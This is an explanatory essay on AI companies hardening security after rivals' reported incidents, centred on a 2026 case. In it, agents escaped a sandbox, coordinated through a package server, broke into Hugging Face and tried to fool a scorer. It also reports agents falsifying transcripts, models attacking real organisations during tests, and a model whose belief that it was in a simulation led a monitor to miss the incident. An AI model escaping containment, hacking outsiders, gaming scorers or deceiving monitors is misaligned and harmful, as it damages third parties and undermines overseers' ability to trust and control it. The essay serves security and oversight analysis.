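# Should AI companies raise their security standards when other companies report incidents with frontier models?

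## What does it mean to raise security pre-emptively?

Pre-emptive hardening means that a company tightens its security in response to an incident someone else has made public, before it has evidence that the reported problem affects it. The report may come from a competitor, a researcher, a government or a newspaper. Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, have to guard those models against theft and against abuse by customers, and lately they have also had to protect other people from the models. They learn about these dangers partly from their own systems and partly from such reports.

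Other AI companies faced this choice on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped their sandbox (an isolated computer environment for training or testing) during an internal test of hacking skill and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next morning, any other AI company may well have been running similar tests, and would not yet have searched its own logs for similar incidents. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary. It did not name the outside software that its models had exploited until a week later, so other companies could not at first be sure whether they ran the same product. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that AI executives were still pressing OpenAI for details on 24 July.

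The company could wait until the facts are in, or it could shut down every test it runs. Most sensible responses fall between these two, and which one fits depends first on the kind of report the company has received.

### Four kinds of report

Sometimes outsiders misuse a model as users of the ordinary product, without stealing the model itself. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) collects such cases, and the culprits include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals.

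Other incidents involve theft or unauthorised access. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model and can use it without being monitored. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. Outsiders can also gain access to a model without copying its weights. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the model's limited release began. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as perhaps the most significant of several lapses at Anthropic that spring.

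In other reports, no outsider attacked anyone, but a model acted outside its task. The Hugging Face break-in is one example. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts another that OpenAI had described a day earlier, in which the company paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

The last kind of report describes a new hacking ability and may not involve an incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Such a report matters to other companies because attackers who get a comparable tool become more dangerous to everyone with a network.

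### Three threats, and why they need separate accounts

A threat model is a company's account of who or what could harm it, how they could do so, how likely the harm is, and how severe it would be. An AI company's threat model needs to cover people who try to steal its model weights, users who misuse its product, and its own models. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, addresses these three threats separately under security, safeguards and alignment.

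The threat from a company's own models is the one that written policies have been slowest to take in. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. All twelve included safeguards against misuse of a deployed model and eleven included protection of the weights, but METR listed misalignment or loss of control as a covered threat for only three: Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. (Magic and Microsoft had neighbouring categories about autonomy.)

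These threats arrive by different routes, so a report about one is poor evidence about the others. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. Even perfect encryption of the weights would not have closed this gap in the defence against misuse, and a competitor who read about it learned nothing about whether its own sandboxes were secure.

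The same is true within a single threat. RAND's researchers concluded that investing in defenses against one category of attack, such as malicious code, does not make up for gaps in defenses against another, such as physical break-ins or bribery. Similar incidents can also have different causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models reached real systems because an outside contractor had misconfigured a test environment, and a fourth in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A company that had copied only OpenAI's repairs might still have been vulnerable to both kinds of incident.

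An important exception is that a defence against one threat can also work against another. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the strongest class of defences, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat a misaligned model as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against hostile states, though the draft does not yet contain measures specific to misaligned models. For instance, a physical cap on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights would hinder both a spy and a runaway model. So some of the hardening that the Hugging Face report prompted could keep thieves out, even though the report gave other companies little evidence about whether thieves were at work. Defences against misuse overlap much less with those against theft and misaligned models, because misusers have valid accounts.

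### What "security standards" covers

Raising security pre-emptively mainly means restricting access to the model weights. RAND's intermediate security levels call for storing weights only on servers and letting authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk at an AI safety conference, that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops. RAND's experts disagree about how many people should have access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a cut was neither necessary nor feasible.

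Network isolation ranges from a sandbox with no route to the internet to an "air gap", meaning no connection to any outside network. The SL5 draft requires an air gap for training and internal use of the most sensitive models. Monitoring means keeping logs and having people or software examine them. Its weak point is coverage, because a company cannot later search records it never kept. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, notes that the company's offline monitoring still missed some employees and some use of sensitive computing clusters.

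The SL5 draft has five grades of staff vetting. The lowest involves baseline checks, and the highest two involve interviews with the person and with referees. Entry to the most sensitive rooms requires two people together. The remaining part is incident response, which covers who takes charge when something goes wrong, with what authority and how fast.

Real plans rarely cover all five areas equally. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planned new network and access protections across its research systems, tighter confinement of running code, more monitoring and a centralised response process. None of the plan's headings covers staff vetting, which is reasonable because the intruders were models.

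### RAND's five levels and where companies stand

The strength of these defences is usually measured by the security levels in the same 2024 RAND study. The study lists 38 ways of stealing weights, with security experts' judgements of how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker. It defines each security level by the class of attacker that a system at that level should stop, and the levels are cumulative.

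| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
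| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weight storage, eight independent layers |

The definition of the highest security level offers weaker assurance than those below it. An SL3 system can "likely" thwart the attackers it is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unattainable. Thiergart and colleagues want to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could put it in place within six months of deciding to.

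The levels also apply only to theft of weights, so a company could reach SL4 and have the same trouble with misuse as one at SL1. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out a parallel scale for research know-how, which is harder to protect because some of it can be passed on in a short conversation.

It is hard to establish where companies stand on the scale because they do not say publicly. Thiergart noted this in May 2025 and estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few had perhaps started on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. A July 2025 policy paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, held that no company met SL3. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and credited Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs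 to run. An undated blog post, *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, put OpenAI's published controls at SL2 or slightly better.

The companies' own statements do not settle what it means to raise security pre-emptively. Anthropic's stated goal is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights, but it says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels in its safety framework, but it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures, according to a footnote reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's index, in which the best overall grade is a C+, scores safety practice in general, not security alone.

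The estimates suggest that the leading companies moved from between SL2 and SL3 in mid-2025 to about SL3 a year later. These estimates are judgements based on published material or private conversations, not audits. Still, nobody rates any company fully at SL4, so it would be unwise to count on any of them to stop a determined state attacker.

Whether SL3 is enough is a separate question. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considered it appropriate for the models of its day because the main worry was criminals stealing weights and publishing them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for protection against the class of attacker that SL4 is meant to stop, for the riskier models that companies use internally. News of models' hacking ability is directly relevant to this question. The essay suggests that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may already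 rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. If ordinary criminals gain tools like that, a company at SL3 becomes less safe even though its own security hasn't changed.

### A ladder of responses

A company that receives a report can respond in four ways, listed in rising order of their usual cost.

1. **Search its own records.** In a retrospective review the company looks through its past logs for the kind of event that someone else has reported. This takes staff time and leaves everyone else's work alone.
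2. **Apply cheap fixes.** The company installs a patch, closes an internet route that nobody needs, cancels old passwords or turns on missing logs. If the report proves to be a false alarm, little is lost.
3. **Add lasting controls.** Examples are a rebuilt test environment, a shorter list of people with access to the weights, or stricter vetting. Staff live with these every day, and RAND warned that SL4 demands significantly more sacrifice of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some controls also depend on new buildings or new hardware, which take years.
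4. **Pause work.** The company stops a test, a training run or a release until it knows more.

The measures are listed by typical cost, but a company need not take them in order. It might halt one risky test for a day while it searches its logs, which would cost far less than rebuilding the test environment.

The lower two steps are hardly controversial. RAND includes following security news and acting on it among the measures for SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs, so a company that ignored others' incidents altogether would not meet even that level. People seriously disagree about lasting controls and pauses, which require a company to give up something of value based on another company's report.

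Whether a security measure is pre-emptive depends on what the company knows when it takes it. On 21 July OpenAI said that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI was reacting to a failure of its own, but the same controls would have been pre-emptive if a competitor had imposed them the next day. Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July, so any measures it took afterwards to deal with them were no longer pre-emptive. A company that searches for incidents and finds none is still acting pre-emptively if it then hardens its systems, although the search result is only as reliable as the logs it is based on.

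Security work that was already under way counts as a response to a reported incident only to the extent that the company speeds it up or expands it because of the report. Anthropic, for example, plans a major hardening of its internal systems by July 2027. It postponed another security project to speed up that work in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure.

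## How did one company's incident in July 2026 warn the others?

Some OpenAI staff had been seeing signs of trouble for about eight weeks before the company announced the Hugging Face break-in. Other AI companies had only the announcement, but at least one of them, Anthropic, made better use of it than OpenAI had made of the earlier signs, and found break-ins by its own models that it hadn't known about.

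### The signals inside OpenAI

The models that broke out were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with tools such as a command line. They installed software from a shared package server, an internal store of programs run with a product called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other messages on this server on 12 May, when one left a message requesting a file that it needed for its task but could not reach. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the disallowed internet access, but training and testing continued.

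On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. They saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI later established that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before.

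That advice is easier to understand because this was a hacking test. A model told to hack will scan networks, so an alarm during the test looks like a sign that the test is working. The message board was harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable. While investigating the outage the next day, responders discovered that someone had administrator control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, closed the flaws they had found and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents used a different flaw to reach the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

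OpenAI responded in early July, and its repairs worked against the flaws it knew about. It seems to have treated the event as a damaged server to be repaired. The responders of 27 June had already described agents cooperating through a message board, but OpenAI writes that in early July neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. People at the company had all the important information between them before 7 July, but those who could have kept the tests switched off apparently did not have all of it.

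The delay may also have made the models behave worse. The unreleased model that drove most of the attack had been in training during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. On 8 July, agents running that model set up a new message board, in a different form, on the rebuilt server. OpenAI reports the overlap but does not claim that the model learned to set up message boards in training, though it is reasonable to worry that it did.

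Weekend timing could also have played a part. The alarm on 27 June, the discovery on 5 July and the alarm that finally exposed the problem on 19 July all came on weekends, when fewer senior people are likely to be at work. Hugging Face's intruders also moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day.

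OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Stopping the run on 27 June would have meant losing one set of test results. Keeping the tests off after 5 July until someone had worked out what the agents were doing might have meant a delay of days or weeks. Either decision would probably have prevented the attack in the form it took, although the same behaviour could have surfaced in a later test.

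### How OpenAI learned whose agents they were

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses AI models to sort security signals from noise, and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from end to end, in more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, but suggested it could have been a commercial model whose user had got around its safeguards or a freely downloadable one. Nothing in the disclosure pointed to a laboratory's own test, so an AI company that read it on 16 July would naturally have taken it as a report about outside attackers using AI.

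OpenAI was one of those readers. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. This was a sensible question, but it only covered the possibility that OpenAI was a victim.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm, and within six hours responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The alarm concerned OpenAI's own research infrastructure, not Hugging Face. Agents running another unreleased model were by then attacking that infrastructure, using material that earlier agents had left behind. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials during its own clean-up. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI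 disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

In that first announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The alarm on 19 July did come from inside OpenAI, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. If the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the break-in from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's public notice gave OpenAI details to compare with its own findings, which is probably one reason it reached the right explanation only a day after the alarm.

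OpenAI then searched further back, and by 28 July it had found a small number of other cases in which its models had used strangers' leaked passwords on public services, including a few during other tests. It found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The technical report later added that agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials as early as May, in unrelated work. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July incident, but its models were using other people's accounts without permission about seven weeks before the attack.

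### What METR and Redwood Research found

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out five weeks after the announcement. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

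OpenAI at first wrote, on 21 July, that the models carried out the attack to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents were looking for any way to get a passing score.

This difference affects what a company should check in its own systems. If models break out to steal answers, the company can store the answers more securely. If they break out because they cannot complete the task honestly, the company should look for broken tasks, and hiding the answers will not help much.

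According to the report, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack's growth quickly joined in, which makes the attack look less like the work of a few odd agents. They recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. A rival that tested its agents one at a time could therefore underestimate the danger. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. Most of the rest came from the unreleased model.

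The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts (the records of what each agent did), so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had succeeded in falsifying about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. Greenblatt adds that they did not see agents alter the original records from which the transcripts came. A company that plans to rely on its logs for retrospective reviews should still check whether its models can write to them.

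The investigation dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as relevant, so OpenAI is the only source for the signals of May and June. It had little reason to invent them, since they reflect badly on it, but nobody outside the company has checked whether the list is complete. The investigation also did not examine the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the terms of the engagement, although the investigators state that the text notes any other removal important to their conclusions.

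### Anthropic searches its records

Anthropic started a retrospective review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the organisations concerned on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs, each a single attempt by a model at one task, and that six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in at a real organisation.

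In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The earliest incident was in April, so Anthropic had gone about three months without noticing.

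All six runs took place in test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude could use that connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a previously unknown flaw to get out.

Anthropic found these incidents because it searched for the outcome OpenAI had reported, a model reaching the internet from a supposedly sealed test, and not just for the route OpenAI's agents had taken. Checking only whether Anthropic ran the same package server with the same flaw would have been faster but would have missed all three incidents.

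Incidents at both companies also involved models that had trouble completing their tests, a similarity that a search for the same software flaw would not reveal. In two of Anthropic's three cases, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. OpenAI's agents had started cheating when they faced impossible tasks. A handful of cases can't establish a cause, but they gave other companies a reason to check whether each test can be solved, which is easy to do.

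Anthropic had spent the spring on a large effort to harden its internal systems, but it later said this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most tests it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

That was unlikely to be enough, because a random sample can easily miss rare events. If a company reads a random 1% of 141,006 transcripts, six of which record a break-in, the chance that its sample includes at least one of the six is about 6%. A 10% sample raises the chance to about 47%, and the reviewer must still recognise the break-in.

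Incidents are hard to recognise during a hacking test. In an undated post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm Irregular points out that the logs of such a test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring constantly flags legitimate activity. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, mostly late in a run, after hundreds of steps. OpenAI's on-call staff faced the same difficulty on 27 June. The reported incident helped Anthropic because reviewers could then look for contact with the real internet instead of anything suspicious in a record full of simulated crime.

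### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's first search was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set of runs that the search had overlooked and that also turned out to have had internet access. Among them was a fourth incident in an environment built by the same partner, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January 2026. (This is separate from the UK AI Security Institute's incident.)

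Anthropic's search was incomplete because it covered only the transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had also left the search to AI agents because it wanted to disclose quickly. The original problem was a mistaken belief about which environments were sealed, and a search based on the company's own list of exposed systems can repeat that mistake.

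Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The headline of Stan (2026), *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, wrongly credits the large scan with finding the incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

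The larger scan is better evidence than the first that nothing else serious remains, because it started from far fewer assumptions and recovered all four known cases, though four cases are a small test of a search method. Anthropic also reports a weakness in using AI to read such records. It tested a new set of monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, on the known incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. That model repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and this reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

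The fuller investigation changed Anthropic's explanation as well as its count. On 30 July, the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. In its 9 September assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. A competitor that acted only on the July account would have fixed its network settings but not addressed its models' behaviour.

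### Had the victims noticed?

Press accounts suggest that the victims of these break-ins did not notice them, which gives companies more reason to search their own records. Gold, in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies' systems during testing*, wrote for CNN that none of the organisations had realised they had been hacked. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the targeted companies had discovered the breaches "until this week". That timing is slightly wrong for Anthropic, which had identified the incidents on Friday of the previous week.

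Anthropic's post is not entirely consistent about whether all three organisations had failed to detect the activity. Anthropic first writes that the two organisations it had reached had not detected it, and that it was still trying to reach the third. Later, it writes that the affected organisations had not detected the activity and that it had since reached out to all three. The evidence is therefore good for two of the organisations, but for the third it rests on this more general statement, which does not mention any reply.

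Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed within days. It runs a large platform with its own security team, and hundreds of agents were attacking it at once. Claude was working alone, and at least one of the websites it attacked lacked several common security practices, according to Irregular. An AI company is less likely to hear about a break-in from outside if the break-in is quiet or the victim's security is weak. Even Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI contacted it with the matching credentials.

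### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

More disclosures followed within a week of Anthropic's. According to ComplexDiscovery, OpenAI reported an incident on 4 August, separate from the Hugging Face attack, that occurred while its models were being tested in an environment run by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* then cited unnamed people who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular. On 6 August, The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed it was investigating an incident and had attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular that accidentally gave the model internet access.

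Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) counted three companies whose models had compromised outside organisations during tests with the same firm, Irregular. The incidents were not independent of each other, so they did not prove that every laboratory's tests were reaching outside systems, though an executive at a fourth company could easily have read the headlines that way. Irregular maintains that all the later disclosures refer to the issue that one customer had made public on 30 July. It traces that issue to one test scenario, for which its engineers had invented a company name that they later discovered matched a real website.

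This explanation fits the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic's three July incidents each involved a different scenario. Still, much of what looked like an industry-wide pattern was one supplier's mistake appearing in several customers' records. The 30 July disclosure gave companies that used Irregular a strong, specific reason to check whether they were affected. Companies with no connection to Irregular learned mainly that their threat models should include outside testers.

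Irregular had also fixed the problem before the first of these disclosures. By then, its other customers could not prevent harm by searching their records for this fault, but they could find out whether their models had harmed someone and tell the victims. A company that thought only about protecting itself would overlook this benefit of retrospective review.

Google reportedly confirmed an incident from May only after a press report in September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made theirs public well before then.

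### What the comparison shows about searching one's own records

The table lists the disclosures with the clearest dates and contents. It includes Hugging Face because its notice on 16 July was the first public report of the incident.

| Company | What prompted it to look | When it looked | What it found | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | Week of 13 July | A break-in by AI agents of unknown origin | 16 July |
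| OpenAI | An internal alarm | 19–20 July | Its own agents had broken into Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first search | OpenAI's disclosure | 23–24 July | Three incidents in six of 141,006 runs | 30 July |
| Anthropic, later search | Preparing transcripts for METR | August | A fourth incident, from January | 9 September |
| OpenAI, tests with Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | A separate incident in Irregular's environment | 4 August |
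| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | An incident in a test with Irregular | By 6 August |

Only Anthropic's first search was clearly prompted by a competitor's report. Meta may have searched for the same reason, or because Irregular had found the fault and was going through its logs, or because a journalist had asked questions. There is therefore only one well-documented example of disclosure prompting a rival to find real problems, but it is a strong one. Anthropic says it searched because of OpenAI's disclosure, and its ordinary monitoring had missed all three incidents, the earliest for about three months.

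The search was also fast, giving Anthropic its first results within two days, when OpenAI had still not named the software its models had exploited. Anthropic did not need that detail, and it did not have to decide whether OpenAI's account was fully accurate, because searching its own transcripts would be informative either way. The search did require Anthropic to have kept those transcripts. A company that deletes test records after a month could have run the same search in July and truthfully reported that it had found nothing.

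A retrospective review can be useful even when it turns up no break-in. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent tests in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything beyond the sandbox, which it could fix before they caused harm.

That result is unusual because it is public. A company that finds a break-in has to tell the victims, and the news is then likely to get out. A company that searches and finds nothing has little reason to announce it, and one that never searched has nothing to announce, so outsiders can't tell the two apart. They could easily have mistaken Google's silence over the summer for a clean record.

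The disclosures cannot show how common such incidents are, because they come from companies that had something to report, and several of those companies share a supplier. Estimating a rate would also require reports of searches that found nothing, including how many runs each search covered, how far back the records went and what the company counted as an incident. Anthropic gave the number of runs for its July search and urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. That search is also a reason to read any such report carefully, since it covered 141,006 runs and missed an incident that had been in Anthropic's records since January.

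## Why raise security before being hit?

Anthropic's search found break-ins that had already happened. Hardening is meant to prevent future ones. It usually costs more than a search, so a company needs a stronger reason to do it. People who favour acting early tend to give four reasons: strong controls take a long time to build, some losses are permanent, AI companies are similar enough that an incident at one is evidence about the others, and attackers will soon have similarly capable models. These arguments support different measures, and two of them conflict.

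### Strong controls take months to build

If models gain hacking ability faster than companies can build defences, a company that starts building only after an attack will face much stronger attackers before it finishes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured how fast their hacking ability grows. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend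 predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a faster trend or a one-off jump.

Suppose a security control takes 12 months to build, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. Task length would double about 2.55 times (12 ÷ 4.7) while the control was being built, so it would grow about sixfold (2^2.55 ≈ 5.9). If models could handle 16-minute tasks when work on the control began, they could handle tasks of roughly an hour and a half by the time it was ready.

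| Time to build the control | Growth in task length, doubling every 8 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |

Twelve months is a realistic time to put a lasting security control in place. Anthropic, for example, is due to finish hardening its internal systems fourteen months after it sped up the work. Ordinary organisations face delays too. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes setting up a security operations centre, a team that watches a network for attacks, as lengthy and often expensive. The organisation has to agree legal terms and policies, then move data from its live systems to a new platform, before the team can act on anything.

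OpenAI's classification of its most capable models rose a level in less time than such projects take. On 5 February 2026, the company began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in hacking ability, as a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical". A company that started a 12-month project on the first date would have been just over halfway through it by the second. These classifications are one company's judgements on a scale with uneven steps, so they cannot confirm AISI's doubling time, but they do not depend on a trend line either.

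The factor of six is rough. AISI found that leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the factor between about five and eight. Its estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure it properly. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which makes models look weaker than they are. However, METR's separate measurements of general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

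A larger difficulty is that task length does not translate directly into danger. A model that can handle tasks six times as long will not break into six times as many networks. Some defences hardly depend on the attacker's skill. For example, even a better hacker cannot directly reach a server over the internet if the server isn't connected to it. Other defences, such as filters that recognise known patterns of attack, could be out of date before the company finishes installing them. So the calculation is a reason to start early and to choose controls that will still work against a much better attacker. It has little bearing on patches and password changes, which a company can often complete within a day of learning it needs them.

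### Some losses are permanent

A company can usually undo a security measure it regrets, but not the theft of model weights. It therefore has reason to act on weaker evidence when the weights are at stake than when the worst outcome is a few days of disruption.

Standard security advice assumes that victims can recover. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urge leaders to assume that breaches will occur and to focus on fast containment and recovery. That suits a company that mainly fears an outage, because it can restore its systems from backups. An AI company can't undo the theft of its model weights that way, so it has to stop the intruder before the copying is complete. This is why limits on how fast data can leave matter so much at RAND's higher security levels.

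Competitors can also copy a model's ability without touching its weights, through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. AFCEA, a defence and technology association, quotes Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), urging AI companies to take "immediate steps" against distillation campaigns. A company can't take back answers its model has already given, but distillation needs many answers, so a company that notices partway through can still prevent much of the loss by blocking the accounts involved. The case for acting without evidence is therefore weaker for distillation than for the theft of weights.

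The permanence of a loss makes it worse but not more likely. If a company cites the danger of theft to justify tightening security after a report like OpenAI's, which was not about theft, it is relying on a danger it already knew about. That danger may be a good reason to tighten security, but it was an equally good reason before the report.

The damage from stolen weights also shrinks with time. If anyone can download an equally capable model a year later, the thief has gained at most a year. Someone who argues that attackers will soon have comparable models must therefore accept that stolen weights lose their value quickly. But a thief with a year's head start on the best hacking model could still do great harm while defenders repair the flaws it can find. Together, these points justify strict protection for a company's newest models and much less for those that open alternatives have already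 matched.

### AI companies share methods, suppliers and attackers

One company's incident is evidence about another only if the two are alike in some relevant way, and frontier AI companies often are. They train similar models, run them with similar tools and hire the same outside testers. Anthropic's review after the Hugging Face disclosure showed that a rival could have the same kind of problem without knowing it. AISI's measurements suggest that the models' abilities are similar too, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, from two different companies, both broke the earlier trend within a short period. When one company reports a new hacking ability, its closest competitors should expect their own models to have it soon, if they don't already.

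How much a company should infer from another company's incident depends on what the two share. If the incident involved a software product or contractor, the company can check whether it uses the same one. But if the companies have similar training methods, it can't look up whether its own agents would also start cheating on a task they couldn't complete, and no patch would fix the problem if they would. Such reports are hard to dismiss but give little guidance on which control to add, so testing agents and searching for similar behaviour makes more sense than rebuilding controls immediately.

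Organisations can share attackers as well as weaknesses. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* covers an alert of 30 November 2026 about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA found that these frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more varied ways into each. When attacking one more organisation takes almost no extra effort, a report from one victim is a fair sign that similar organisations are also targets.

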